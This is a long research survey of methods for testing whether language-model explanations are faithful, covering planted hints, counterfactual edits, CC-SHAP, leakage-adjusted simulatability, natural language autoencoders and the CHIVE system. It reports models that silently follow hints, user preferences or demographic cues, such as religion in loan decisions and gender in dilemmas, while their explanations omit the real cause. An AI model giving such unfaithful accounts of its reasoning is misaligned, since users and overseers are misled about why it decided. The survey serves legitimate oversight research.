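The researchers tested seven models on hiring, loans and university admissions. The system found influences of gender, race and religion that earlier studies had identified by hand, and new ones such as Spanish fluency and the formality of an applicant's writing. Two loan applications differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion. Claude Sonnet 4 rejected one, describing the applicant's debt-to-income ratio as an insurmountable concern, and approved the other, describing the same ratio as outweighed by creditworthiness. Across 2,500 applications, it approved members of minority religions 3.7 percentage points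 more often, and it cited religion in 12.4 percent of the cases where the decision changed.

The model answered each version only once, so the difference within a single pair like this could be due to chance. The evidence is the imbalance across thousands of applications, which a few odd edits are also less likely to distort. However, the 30 percent limit is arbitrary. The results would exclude a factor that the model cited in 40 percent of the changed decisions, even though its explanations omitted that factor in the other 60 percent.

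### Planting a hint

A planted hint is an insertion that points to a particular answer. The evaluator adds it to a question and looks at the cases where the model switches to the hinted answer. In those cases, an explanation that does not mention the hint fails the test. Hints weaken the objection about shifted attention. An odd adverb might change an answer for many reasons, but a model that regularly switches to whichever answer a hint names is almost certainly using the hint.

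Miles Turpin and colleagues made this kind of test well known in 2023. They gave language models questions designed to bias the answers, and found that the models' step-by-step explanations did not mention these biases, such as a tendency to agree with the user's suggestion. Later researchers have hidden the answer in metadata, marked it with black squares, or attributed it to a Stanford professor.

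Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, repeated the test with three small models. In every setting, at least 80 percent of the explanations failed, and nearly all failed when the hint was metadata or black squares. But Zaman and Srivastava argue that an explanation that doesn't mention the hint may only be incomplete, because any short text has to leave things out.

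To support this, they took many samples per question and calculated the chance that at least one of k explanations mentions the hint. For the professor's hint, the chance reached almost 90 percent at k = 16 for Gemma 3 4B but stayed below 50 percent for the other two models. Extra samples made little difference for the metadata and black-square hints.

The 90 percent figure is possible even if each explanation rarely mentions the hint. If every explanation had only a 13 percent chance of mentioning it, the chance of at least one mention in 16 would be 1 − 0.87¹⁶, or about 89 percent. A user normally sees one explanation, and that one would usually omit the hint. Zaman and Srivastava also found that part of a hint's influence on the answer can pass through reasoning that never mentions the hint. Such reasoning has some causal faithfulness, but an auditor who reads it still doesn't learn why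 the model changed its answer. They are right about the narrower point that omitting the hint does not by itself prove the rest of the explanation false.

Newer reasoning models write a long chain of thought before their answer and mention hints more often there. Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, examined 10,506 cases in which 12 open-weight models followed a misleading hint. In 11.8 percent of them, neither the reasoning nor the answer text acknowledged the hint. In more than half, the answer text did not acknowledge it. The share of cases in which only the reasoning acknowledged the hint ranged from 19.6 percent for Qwen3.5-27B to 94.7 percent for Step-3.5-Flash. A builder who shows users a short explanation and hides the reasoning should therefore test that explanation separately.

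The rates also depend on the method used to identify mentions. *Lie to Me* (2026) reports that models acknowledged hints based on sycophancy 53.9 percent of the time when Claude Sonnet classified the responses, but 97.3 percent when another automated method did. In Sonnet's classifications, models acknowledged hints that involved breaking rules most often, at 78 to 79 percent. This is somewhat encouraging for oversight, but the other method ranked the types of hint differently.

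Most of these studies put the hint in the user's message, but an agent can also pick up the same information from emails it reads or files it searches. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies*, tested 15 open-weight models with cues placed either in the user's message or in the result of a tool call. One scenario is a county board's vote on resettling Afghan refugees, with a cue about the user's political views. The cue is either a plain summary or raw material such as emails and browsing history.

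Gema and colleagues checked whether models said they had decided to tailor the answer to the user's preference. This is a stricter test than checking whether they mentioned the preference, because a model can note the user's views once and then argue for them without saying that it is doing so. They counted only cases where the same model had taken no firm position without the cue. All 15 models stated the decision less often when the cue came from a tool than when it came from the user's message, and less often when they had to infer the preference from raw material. The gap between the user's message and the tool ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning did not reliably close this gap.

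The models could read the cues, since each of the 11 tested identified the preference correctly more than 80 percent of the time in a separate task. Good results on tests that put hints in the user's message therefore don't guarantee faithful explanations from an agent that works with documents. A second judge from another company reproduced the main findings but found more stated decisions for every model, so the exact rates are again uncertain.

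### Letting the model propose the edit

In all these tests, the evaluator chooses the edit. An evaluator can also ask the model to edit the input so that its own answer would change, which is called a counterfactual self-explanation. If the model replaces "dull" with "gripping" to make a negative review positive, anyone can run the model on the edited review to check whether it classifies the review as positive.

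In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (September 2026), Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues tested ten Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models on film reviews and a two-label version of e-SNLI. Each model classified a text, made a minimal edit meant to reverse its own label, and then classified the edited text. The researchers counted an edit as faithful if the label changed.

The success rate depended heavily on size. The table shows averages over three ways of prompting.

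| Task | Family | Smallest model | Largest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | Llama 3 | 4.2% (1B) | 89.3% (70B) |
| Film reviews | Qwen2.5 | 12.4% (1.5B) | 87.3% (72B) |
| Sentence pairs | Llama 3 | 19.8% (1B) | 88.5% (70B) |
| Sentence pairs | Qwen2.5 | 51.4% (1.5B) | 93.6% (72B) |

Each doubling in model size went with a rise of about 12 percentage points. Larger models also concentrated more of their edits on words that human annotators had marked as evidence. Kalyvas and colleagues take this as a sign that larger models are better at finding the evidence behind their own decisions, but agreement with annotators measures plausibility rather than faithfulness.

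The paper also reports that asking a model to list the important words before editing made the edits look more human but less faithful. Its table supports only part of this claim. Averaged over all models and both tasks, 62.9 percent of these edits changed the label, compared with 61.8 percent for the simple prompt. The rate was 65.4 percent when the model could still see its original classification in the conversation.

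A model can write a successful edit without knowing how it makes its own decisions. In the sample prompt, a review that calls a film dull and predictable becomes one that calls it engaging and enjoyable, and almost any competent classifier would change its label in response. Large models may succeed mainly because they have learned what positive reviews look like. The researchers measured how close the edits stayed to the original, which guards against complete rewrites, but they did not check whether one model's edits work equally well on another. If they do, the edits reflect the task more than the model that wrote them.

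## Testing whether answer and explanation rest on the same evidence

Tests that edit the input examine only a model's inputs and outputs. In *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, Parcalabescu and Frank (2023) argue that such tests measure whether a model's answers and explanations fit together, which they call self-consistency, rather than faithfulness. A model could compute its answer with one set of parameters and write its explanation with another, and the two could still agree on every input an evaluator tries. They compare the evaluator to a police officer who may question a suspect for hours before the story breaks down, whereas a lie detector would use signs that the suspect cannot easily suppress.

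Siegel and colleagues reply that an edit reveals something about the computation. If inserting a word changes the model's probabilities, the answer depends on that word in that context, and an explanation may or may not reflect that dependence. They add that looking inside a model is not automatically more reliable. For example, one method used activations to detect answers that a model "knew" were untrue, but later researchers found that it often picked up features unrelated to knowledge.

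The reply seems right for explanations that name the inputs behind a decision, since such an explanation can be faithful even if a separate computation produced it. The objection is stronger against claims about how a model got from the input to the answer, such as the claim that it carried a digit when adding 36 and 59. Editing the input can rarely show whether such claims are true.

### Comparing what each word contributes

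Parcalabescu and Frank's measure, CC-SHAP, compares how much each input word contributes to the answer with how much it contributes to the explanation. It calculates these contributions using Shapley values, which game theory uses to divide a joint payout fairly among players. Here the players are the input words or pieces of words, and the payout is the probability the model gives to its output.

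To find a word's Shapley value, imagine hiding the whole input and then revealing the words one at a time. When the word appears, the probability of the output rises or falls. The size of the change depends on which words are already visible, so the Shapley value is the average change over all possible orders. For word j of an input with N words, it is

φⱼ = Σ [|S|! (N − |S| − 1)! / N!] · [v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S)]

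The sum is over every set S of the other words, and v(S) is the probability when only the words in S are visible. The values of all the words add up to the probability with the full input minus the probability with every word hidden. The number of sets doubles with each extra word, so CC-SHAP estimates the values from a random sample of sets.

The calculation then has three steps:

1. Divide each word's Shapley value for the answer by the sum of the absolute values. This gives each word a share between −1 and 1.
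2. Do the same for every word of the explanation, and average the shares over the explanation.
3. Compute the cosine similarity of the two lists of shares, a and e, which is Σ aⱼeⱼ / (√Σaⱼ² · √Σeⱼ²).

A score of 1 means that the input words contribute to the answer and the explanation in the same proportions. A score of 0 means that the two sets of contributions are unrelated. A score of −1 means that the proportions are the same but the effects are opposite, so words that favour the answer count against the explanation, and words that count against the answer favour the explanation.

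Suppose a classifier reads the review "not very good", answers "negative" and explains "not enjoyable". The probability of "negative" is 50 percent with all the words hidden, 70 percent with only "not" visible, 10 percent with only "good", and 90 percent with both. Revealing "very" never changes it. If "not" is revealed before "good", each adds 20 points. If "good" is revealed first, it subtracts 40 points and "not" then adds 80. Each case covers half of the possible orders, so averaging the two gives Shapley values of 0.5 for "not", −0.1 for "good" and 0 for "very". The table shows the shares, with invented figures for the explanation.

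| Output | not | very | good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer: "negative" | 0.83 | 0 | −0.17 |
| Explanation: "not" | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Explanation: "enjoyable" | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| Explanation, average | 0.50 | 0.15 | 0.35 |

The cosine similarity of the first and last rows is about 0.67. If the explanation had depended mainly on "very", with shares of 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2, the similarity would have been 0.08.

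The example also shows why a good explanation may score well below 1. On average, the word "good" makes the answer "negative" less likely, but it helps the model write "enjoyable". An explanation that correctly described how "not" reverses "good" would lose points for the same reason, so the score can't be read as a percentage of faithfulness.

### What CC-SHAP found, and what it misses

Parcalabescu and Frank tested 11 open models, including GPT-2, Llama 2, Mistral and Falcon, on 100 examples from each of five tasks. For explanations written after the answer, average consistency scores were between −0.27 and 0.26. The chat versions of Llama 2 and Mistral scored higher than their base models on every task, but Falcon showed no such pattern. Larger models were not clearly more consistent.

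The researchers ran several earlier tests on the same models and examples. For the smallest Llama 2 base model on e-SNLI, the share of explanations judged faithful ranged from 1 to 65 percent, depending on the test. Results can differ this way partly because some tests reward a stable answer and others reward a changed one. GPT-2 hardly ever changed its answer, whatever the researchers did to the question or the reasoning, so on e-SNLI it scored 100 percent on two tests of the first kind and 0 percent on three of the second.

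The self-consistency objection applies to CC-SHAP too, as Parcalabescu and Frank acknowledge. Two quite different computations can depend on the same words in the same proportions. Parcalabescu and Frank count it as an advantage that the measure needs no edited inputs, but computing Shapley values also changes the input, because it involves hiding words and observing the output.

CC-SHAP also does not measure what the explanation means. The explanation "not long" might depend on the words of the review in much the same way as "not enjoyable" and so get a similar score, although it gives a different reason. Word-insertion tests at least check whether the explanation mentions the relevant word.

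### Do label and explanation fail together?

In 2021, Wiegreffe and colleagues looked for a link between the labels and free-text explanations that models produce. They tested small T5 models trained on e-SNLI or CoS-E to write a label followed by an explanation.

One test adds random noise to the vectors that represent the input words and gradually increases its variance. If the label and the explanation use the same information, both should change little under weak noise and start to get much worse at about the same noise level. The test measures an explanation's quality by how much it helps another model find the correct label.

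On the first version of CoS-E, label accuracy fell most sharply as the variance rose from 15 to 20, and explanation quality was lowest at 20. When asked what people are trying to do when they eat a hamburger with friends, the model answered "have fun" and gave a sensible explanation at variances up to 15. At 20, it no longer gave a valid answer, and its explanation was "a hamburger is a hamburger". Results on the other datasets led to similar conclusions.

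The other test was whether the same input words matter for both the label and the explanation. The researchers measured a word's importance by how much a tiny change in its vector would change the model's score for the label. They masked the most important 10, 20 or 30 percent of words and retrained the model on the masked texts. The quality of its explanations fell more than when the researchers masked random words. Masking the words that mattered most for the explanation also lowered label accuracy more than random masking did.

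Wiegreffe and colleagues describe both properties as necessary but not sufficient for faithfulness. Strong noise makes the input unreadable, so it would degrade any two outputs at the same time, even a label and an unrelated translation. Dependence on the same words is also weak evidence. The invented classifier and the crowd worker's sentence about holding a stick both depend on "empty-handed", but the sentence is still an unfaithful account of the classifier.

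A failed test would be more informative than a passed one. If the labels became random while the explanations stayed sensible, the explanations would have to depend on something that the labels do not. This inference still needs care, because one output may be harder to produce than the other. Parcalabescu and Frank also criticise the study for defining only loosely how similar the two outputs had to be.

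### Building pairs with a known answer

These tests disagree, and comparing them with one another cannot show which is right, because nobody knows which explanations are faithful. An evaluator needs cases where the more faithful explanation is known in advance. *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods* (Chan, Kong and Liang, 2022) defines the diagnosticity of a measure as the probability that it scores the more faithful of two explanations higher. The paper uses highlight explanations, where assigning random importance to the words produces an unfaithful example. Free-text explanations need another method, because random text would not pass as an explanation.

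Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, solve this by editing what a model treats as true. For the question "Is Rihanna a singer?", they edit one version of the model to treat Rihanna as a researcher and another to treat her as a lawyer. Both should answer no, but for different reasons, so the explanation "Rihanna is a researcher, not a singer" is faithful to the first version and unfaithful to the second. In a counting task, the model must say how many of "countertop", "grape" and "kiwifruit" are fruits. An edit that makes it treat the countertop as a fruit and the grape as furniture leaves the answer at two but changes the reason.

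The main experiments supplied the edited facts in the prompt and used explanations written in advance. They covered four tasks and two models, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma 2 9B, which gives eight results per measure. Four of the measures change a chain of thought and record how much the answer's probability changes. Early answering cuts the reasoning short, filler tokens replace it with dots, and adding mistakes inserts an error and lets the model continue. For these three, a large change in probability counts as faithful. Paraphrasing rewords the beginning of the reasoning, which should not change the answer.

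| Measure | Lowest diagnosticity | Highest | Results above 0.5, out of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrasing | 0.51 | 0.61 | 8 |
| CC-SHAP, chain of thought | 0.32 | 0.94 | 6 |
| CC-SHAP, explanation after answer | 0.35 | 0.90 | 5 |
| Filler tokens | 0.27 | 0.82 | 4 |
| Adding mistakes | 0.41 | 0.60 | 4 |
| Early answering | 0.29 | 0.75 | 2 |
| Simulatability | 0.01 | 0.08 | 0 |
| Word insertion | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0 |

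Guessing would score 0.5. Paraphrasing was the most reliable measure, but it beat guessing by a statistically significant margin in only five of the eight results, and even at its best it scored the wrong explanation higher about four times in ten. On fact-checking, the filler-token measure scored 0.82 for Qwen and 0.28 for Gemma, so a builder would need to test it on their own model before relying on it.

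Simulatability and word insertion have very low scores, partly because of the scoring rule. Both measures give coarse verdicts, such as pass or fail, and the formula counts a tie as a miss. A measure that always gave both explanations the same verdict would score zero, although it would be no worse than guessing. Word insertion was also at a disadvantage because an explanation written in advance is very unlikely to mention a randomly inserted word.

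The same rule explains much of the advantage that Zaman and Srivastava found for continuous scores over pass-or-fail versions of the same measures. For Qwen on fact-checking, for example, switching to continuous scores raised the result for the filler-tokens measure from 0.01 to 0.82. Continuous scores rarely tie, so they would gain a lot under this rule even if they contained no more information.

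The benchmark also depends on whether the edits worked. The researchers checked this by comparing the probabilities each edited model assigned to the two explanations, expecting the faithful one to be more probable. It nearly always was on fact-checking, but on the analogy task it was more probable less than half the time. CC-SHAP's highest and lowest scores both came from the analogy task, so they are hard to interpret. All the pairs also test whether a measure can detect a wrong stated reason, not whether it can detect that an explanation omits a bias.

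### How far the measures agree

In their later study of planted hints, Zaman and Srivastava took explanations that had failed because they didn't mention the hint and applied two other measures to them. By the filler-token measure, more than 20 percent were faithful in many settings, and 60 percent in one. The other measure involves training the model to forget a single reasoning step and checking whether its answer changes. For Llama 3.2 3B, at least half of the explanations that could be tested this way passed, whatever the task or kind of hint. Gemma 3 4B did better than Llama on the filler-token measure and worse on the forgetting measure.

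These results may be compatible. An explanation that omits the hint can still contain a step that affects the answer, and one such step is enough to pass the forgetting test.

*Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses training to test whether measures of chain-of-thought faithfulness agree. Its framework, FaithMATE, samples several chains of thought per question, scores them with one measure, and trains the model to prefer the highest-scoring ones. The researchers then check whether scores on the other measures also improve. They used three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters and two sets of multiple-choice questions.

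Training on one of the four measures that change the reasoning text improved the forgetting score in 40 of 48 cases. Training on the forgetting score improved text-based measures in 47 of 55 cases. But the gains were small. On one dataset, even training on the forgetting score itself raised it by only about 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1.

The four text-based measures agreed less with each other. Training on one improved another in 96 of 144 cases, where chance would give about half. Training on the adding-mistakes measure worsened the paraphrasing score in 8 of 12 cases. This makes sense because the paraphrasing measure rewards answers that stay the same when only the wording changes, and a model trained to change its answer when its reasoning changes may also react to harmless rewording.

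The measures improved together, but this does not prove that they track faithfulness. Accuracy on one of the two datasets rose in every configuration, so some of the shared gains may reflect better reasoning. Sun and colleagues do not claim to have validated any of the measures, and they had no cases where they knew the faithful explanation. Their results help a builder see which scores conflict, but the edited models give better evidence about which scores are right.

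### Putting activations into words

All these tests start with an explanation and look for evidence that it matches the model. A natural language autoencoder instead starts with the model's internal state and generates an explanation from it. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) introduced the method.

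An autoencoder is a network that turns its input into a code and then rebuilds the input from the code. Here the input is an activation h from one layer, about two-thirds of the way through a language model, and the code is English text. According to Šekrst and Geld, it works as follows:

1. The verbalizer, a complete copy of the model, receives h in the position where it would normally receive the vector for a word. A fixed prompt asks it to describe the content, and it writes four or five short fragments.
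2. The reconstructor, a copy of the model that stops at the layer h came from, reads the fragments and produces an estimate ĥ.
3. Training reduces the squared distance ‖h − ĥ‖². The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning, with a closer reconstruction earning a higher reward.

The two networks could meet this objective by developing a private code that people cannot read. To prevent this, the developers first trained the verbalizer on Claude's summaries of the text preceding each activation, then penalised it for moving too far from the style of those summaries. For three Claude models, the reconstructions captured about 60 to 80 percent of the variation in the activations, compared with zero for always guessing the average activation.

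Šekrst and Geld's objection still applies to descriptions drawn from activations, even though using activations might seem to answer Parcalabescu and Frank's. Reconstruction rewards a description for identifying an activation, not for explaining what it does. Suppose a description mentions words like "sorry" and "unfortunately" and adds that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The reconstructor may be able to find the right vector from those words alone, so the claim about softening bad news could be true, false or missing without affecting the score. If the claim's wording does change the reconstruction, it improves the score by bringing the vector closer, whether or not the claim is true.

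An experiment by the developers partly supports this argument. They deleted individual claims about the input text from the descriptions and measured how much worse the reconstruction became. Deleting true claims worsened it more than deleting false ones, which connects reconstruction to truth to some extent. But deleting a false claim on a related topic worsened it more than deleting an unrelated one, which suggests that false claims can also help reconstruction if they are close to the topic. Both trends were noisy, and the rate of invented details did not fall during training. None of the deleted claims was about what the model was doing, so the experiment provides little evidence about the statements that matter most in an explanation.

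The descriptions can still point researchers to faults. For some early versions of Claude Opus 4.6, they suggested that the model was treating an English-speaking user as Russian, although nothing in the prompt indicated this. The developers then found faulty training data in which someone had translated the prompts but not the responses, which confirmed the suspicion independently of the descriptions.

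Such confirmation is harder to get for the claim that a model believes it is being tested. The developers made prompts more realistic and steered the model towards or away from this awareness, and the descriptions changed as expected. Šekrst and Geld point out that an activation that merely registered artificial-looking prompts would change in the same way. Anthropic's public announcement, *Natural Language Autoencoders*, presents the method as one that "does speak for itself". The developers more cautiously recommend looking for recurring themes and checking them by other means.

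Šekrst and Geld suggest that an evaluator edit the claim about what the activation does and run the reconstructor again. If the vector stays the same, the reconstruction score doesn't support the claim. If it changes, the evaluator can add the difference to the model's activation and see whether the model's behaviour changes as the claim predicts. The developers did this with "rabbit" and "mouse". They also changed "even numbers are rewarded" to "penalized" in one description, and the model's choices shifted accordingly. This shows that the activation affects the choice, but not that it is a belief, because an activation that only encoded the task's instructions could have had the same effect.

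## Testing whether an explanation predicts further decisions

Someone who understands why a system made one decision should be able to predict some of its other decisions. A simulatability test measures this by having a person or another model predict the system's outputs with and without the explanation. In one such test, people predicted a search-and-rescue agent's next move. The evaluator needs no access to the system's internals and no human-written reference. Choosing which decisions to ask about is the hard part, and different choices have led researchers to quite different conclusions.

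### When the explanation gives away the answer

In the simplest test, a predictor reads an explanation and guesses the decision it explains. But a predictor who reads "This is a contradiction because" already knows the label, whatever comes next. Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, call this leakage. They estimated that about 85 percent of the human explanations in CoS-E and 97 percent of those in e-SNLI leak the label. The e-SNLI figure matches an earlier result by Camburu and colleagues. Hase, Zhang and colleagues don't consider leakage a fault, since a good reason often makes the answer obvious. But a test that rewards leakage can't distinguish a good reason from a bare statement of the label.

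Their measure, leakage-adjusted simulatability (LAS), uses a small language model, T5-Base, as the predictor. It predicts the system's label from the input alone, from the explanation alone, and from both. An item's gain is 1 if adding the explanation to the input changes a wrong prediction to a right one, −1 if it does the opposite, and 0 if it makes no difference. One CoS-E question is about when people buy more products. The worker's explanation was "being able to use", which is the text of a wrong choice. The predictor chose the right answer (an economic boom) from the question alone but a wrong one when the explanation was added, so the gain is −1.

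An explanation counts as leaking if the predictor gets the label right from the explanation alone. The score is then

LAS = ½ · (average gain for leaking explanations + average gain for the others)

Suppose 90 of 100 explanations leak. For these, the predictor is right 70 times without the explanation and 88 times with it, a gain of 20 percentage points. For the other 10, it is right 6 times without the explanation and 5 times with it, a loss of 10 points. Over all 100 items, the explanations add 17 points, but LAS is only 5.

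Hase and colleagues compared human explanations with those of four trained systems. The table shows the predictor's accuracy with both the input and the explanation (in percent), followed by LAS (in points). For the human explanations, the predictor's target was the human label.

| Source of the explanations | e-SNLI: accuracy | e-SNLI: LAS | CoS-E: accuracy | CoS-E: LAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 98.4 | 4.3 | 90.1 | 14.7 |
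| Joint model, label in view | 100.0 | 4.3 | 92.3 | −1.3 |
| Joint model, no label in view | 93.7 | −15.8 | 81.1 | −7.1 |
| Separate models, one explanation per label | 99.8 | 6.7 | 88.5 | 10.3 |
| Separate models, no label in view | 93.9 | 0.6 | 82.2 | 3.8 |

The joint model conditioned on the label has the highest accuracy on both corpora. On CoS-E, however, about 86 percent of its explanations leak the label, and its LAS is close to zero.

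LAS reduces the reward for leaking but doesn't remove it. The leaking group makes up half of the score, and in that group the predictor can still gain just by reading the label off the explanation. The other half can depend on very few items, such as the 3 percent of human explanations in e-SNLI that don't leak.

Leakage also affects human ratings. Crowd workers' ratings of explanation quality had no clear relationship to LAS, and the best predictor of a high rating was whether the explanation gave away the label. Three of the researchers took the predictor's role for 600 items, and their gains correlated only moderately with the model's (0.29). People predicted human labels better than models did but were worse at predicting model labels, so a model predictor is an imperfect substitute for a person.

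### Asking about a different input

The leak matters much less if the predictor has to work out the system's answer to a new question. Suppose a model answers yes to "Can eagles fly?" and explains that all birds can fly. A reader would expect it to answer yes for penguins too. In *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023) use the term counterfactual simulatability for how well an explanation lets people predict such answers. In one of their examples, GPT-4 was asked whether it is hard to get a bacon sandwich in Casablanca. It answered yes, because most Moroccans are Muslim and pork is not commonly eaten there. Asked whether it is hard to find pork belly in Casablanca, it answered no. The explanation was sensible and factually correct, but it would mislead a reader about how GPT-4 answers the second question.

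The method has language models write about ten follow-up questions for each explanation. Human annotators then decide which answer, if any, the explanation implies for each question. They drop the questions for which it implies none, about four in ten. Precision is the share of the remaining questions on which the model gives the implied answer. Generality is one minus the average similarity between these questions. "Humans do not consume meat" has more varied consequences than "Muslims do not consume pork", so it is more general. Precision and generality were unrelated, so an explanation that applies to varied questions does not necessarily predict the model's answers to them.

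On yes-or-no questions that need several facts, precision was about 77 percent for GPT-3.5 and between 81 and 84 percent for GPT-4. Whether the model explained before or after answering made no clear difference. As a check, Chen and colleagues had a model justify the answer it had not chosen, and precision fell from 83.4 to 38.2 percent, so the test can detect very bad explanations. Precision had almost no correlation with how plausible people found an explanation (0.02), although the raters agreed with each other moderately well (0.38). Training a model to write explanations that people like may therefore not improve their precision.

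A precision of 80 percent is hard to interpret because nobody measured how well the annotators would have done without the explanation. Guessing gets half of the yes-or-no questions right, and a reader who expected GPT-4 to answer correctly would do better than guessing.

Some follow-up questions also depend on information that the explanation doesn't contain. Mayne and colleagues point to an example in which a model's explanation for answering that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea is that a hummingbird weighs 2 grams and a pea weighs 1. The follow-up question is whether a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill. A reader can tell from the explanation that the model will compare the two weights, but also has to know what weight the model would give for a dollar bill. A reader who doesn't know this may predict the wrong answer even if nothing is wrong with the explanation.

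### Measuring what the explanation adds

To avoid such questions, Mayne and colleagues took their follow-up questions from tables of data. Six of their seven datasets describe people with a fixed set of features, and the model predicts one of two outcomes, such as whether a patient has heart disease or whether an employee will leave soon. The follow-up is another row from the same table that differs in at most two features. Using real rows also avoids impossible combinations. If an evaluator edits only a patient's age, for example, the result can be a woman in her thirties who went through menopause after 40. The seventh dataset, Moral Machines, consists of dilemmas about a self-driving car whose brakes have failed.

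The predictor always sees the original question, the model's answer and the follow-up question. It makes one prediction without the explanation and one with it. The normalised simulatability gain is the share of possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

NSG = (accuracy with − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If explanations raise a predictor's accuracy from 70 to 80 percent, the predictor has gained 10 of a possible 30 points, so the NSG is one third. A rise from 91 to 94 percent would give the same score. A negative score means the explanations make predictions worse.

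The researchers tested 18 models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3, GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families on 7,000 pairs of questions, with five other models or copies of the same models as predictors. Explanations raised the predictors' average accuracy for all 18 models, by 3.8 to 10.8 points (an NSG of 11.0 to 36.5 percent). For the Qwen 3 models, the explanation shown to users helped more than the reasoning that preceded it, perhaps because the reasoning was over five times as long.

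Part of the gain comes from fewer false predictions of change. When the tested model kept its answer, predictors wrongly predicted a change in 17 to 39 percent of cases without the explanation and 12 to 20 percent with it. The two strongest predictors made this mistake least often and gained only about 5 points from the explanations, while the other three gained 11 to 12. The difference remains after normalising, since these figures give an NSG of about 23 percent for the strong predictors and 34 percent for the weaker ones. An explainer can therefore score higher just because the evaluator chose a weak predictor.

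NSG also varied widely between tasks. It averaged 42.8 percent on the diabetes data and 6.0 percent on Moral Machines, where the explanations of all four Gemma 3 models made predictions worse. In one Moral Machines dilemma, the car can continue into a barrier and kill the four men inside it, or swerve and kill four women who are crossing on a red signal. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, explaining that keeping to the current path is generally better than swerving into pedestrians. When the researchers swapped the genders, it chose to swerve. Both choices spare the women, but the explanation never mentions gender. Claude Opus 4.5 reversed its choice in the same way. Each model answered each version only once, so either reversal could be due to chance, though it is less likely that both were.

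An explanation that misleads all five predictors is worse than none. Such explanations were much more common for the smallest Qwen 3 model (15.1 percent) than for Gemini 3 Flash (5.8 percent). Randomness in the models' answers explains only some of these failures. For Gemma 3 27B, a predictor that always chose the model's most likely answer would reach an NSG of 91.0 percent, while the model's explanations achieved only 34.9 percent.

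In the income data, explanations were more likely to mislead all the predictors when the two people differed in education or occupation, but not when they differed in race, sex or age. Mayne and colleagues conclude that the models mostly have trouble describing complicated reasons and are not hiding social bias. However, a bias that changes only a few decisions would hardly affect the overall rate, which weakens this evidence. In one case, Claude Sonnet 4.5 predicted a high income for a white, never-married manager and a low income for a Black, divorced manager whose description was otherwise the same. It had explained the first prediction mainly by her occupation and mentioned neither race nor marital status.

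### Unexpected behaviour in real conversations

People often want an explanation because a model has done something strange, but a table of patients contains few such cases. *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) looks for such cases in real conversations between users and chatbots. Its system, CHIVE, samples 30 responses to each prompt and uses a language model to flag unexpected behaviour. An agent then edits the prompt in 10 to 15 ways, samples new responses and records how often the behaviour still occurs.

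In one conversation, a user asked Gemma 3 27B to explain an animation script containing the function randomNum(max, min), which multiplies max by a random number between 0 and 1, rounds down and adds min. With the values 10 and 2, the function returns whole numbers from 2 to 11, but Gemma said 2 to 9. It misstated the range in 26 of 30 responses. When the agent renamed the parameters to "a" and "b" and changed nothing else, Gemma made the error in 1 of 30.

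In further edits, Gemma made the error 57 percent of the time with the names "upper" and "lower", compared with 10 percent with "multiplier" and "offset". Showing the function without the rest of the script didn't help. Gemma apparently relied on names that suggest the limits of a range, even though it had traced each step of the arithmetic correctly.

Each experiment yields a claim that a predictor can judge, for example that renaming the parameters would change how often the error occurs by at least 30 percentage points. Karvonen and colleagues labelled a claim true if the edit changed the rate by at least 50 points and false if it changed the rate by at most 15. The false claims are also plausible, because the agent judged them worth testing.

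The researchers first tested whether three tools that read a model's activations help a predictor judge these claims. The tools were an activation oracle, which is a model trained to answer questions about activations; a sparse autoencoder, which breaks an activation into features with short labels; and a natural language autoencoder. The table shows the probability that the predictor rates a random true claim as more likely than a random false one, where guessing would score 0.5.

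| Predictor | Conversation only | With activation oracle | With natural language autoencoder | With sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

None of the tools helped, and two of them made Gemini's predictions clearly worse. The same tools have helped auditors find behaviour that researchers had deliberately trained into a model. In those audits, the tools often pick up a concept that is absent from the prompt, which is itself suspicious. In this test, the cause is usually in the prompt already, and the predictor needs to know whether it affected the behaviour. The natural language autoencoder's descriptions included a connection between the cause and the behaviour for only 0.6 percent of the true claims.

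The descriptions could also mislead the predictor. One user asked what goals people set on the streaming site Twitch but didn't name a channel, and Gemma looked up the channel "xqc", a name it had copied from the default setting of an unrelated tool. The descriptions mentioned generating examples of famous streamers, and xqc is one, so the predictor wrongly concluded that changing the default would make no difference.

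The models' own explanations did no better. Karvonen and colleagues asked Qwen3-8B and the much larger Qwen3.5-397B to explain their behavior, and gave the answers to five predictors of varying strength. The predictors were no more accurate than when they had only the conversation. A model's written reasoning can also give the wrong cause for its decision. When Qwen3-8B had to pick two shows from a list of 14, it wrote in its reasoning that it chose *Phineas and Ferb* because the show was famous. But it picked the show in all 30 responses when it was first in the list, and in only 4 of 30 when it was last.

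These results all concern behaviour that an edit to the prompt can explain. Anyone who can run the model can test such an edit directly, without a prediction. The negative results matter more for questions that no simple edit can settle, such as whether a model privately recognised that it was being tested, because they give little reason to trust the tools there.

### Training models to predict or explain themselves

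Karvonen and colleagues also used the experiments as training data. In each question, they showed one of the two Qwen models one of its own conversations and asked for a yes-or-no answer on whether a particular edit would change its behaviour. They trained Qwen3-8B on about 37,000 of these questions and Qwen3.5-397B on about 40,000. The large model produced its training data by investigating its own behaviour, so its improvement can't come from imitating a stronger model.

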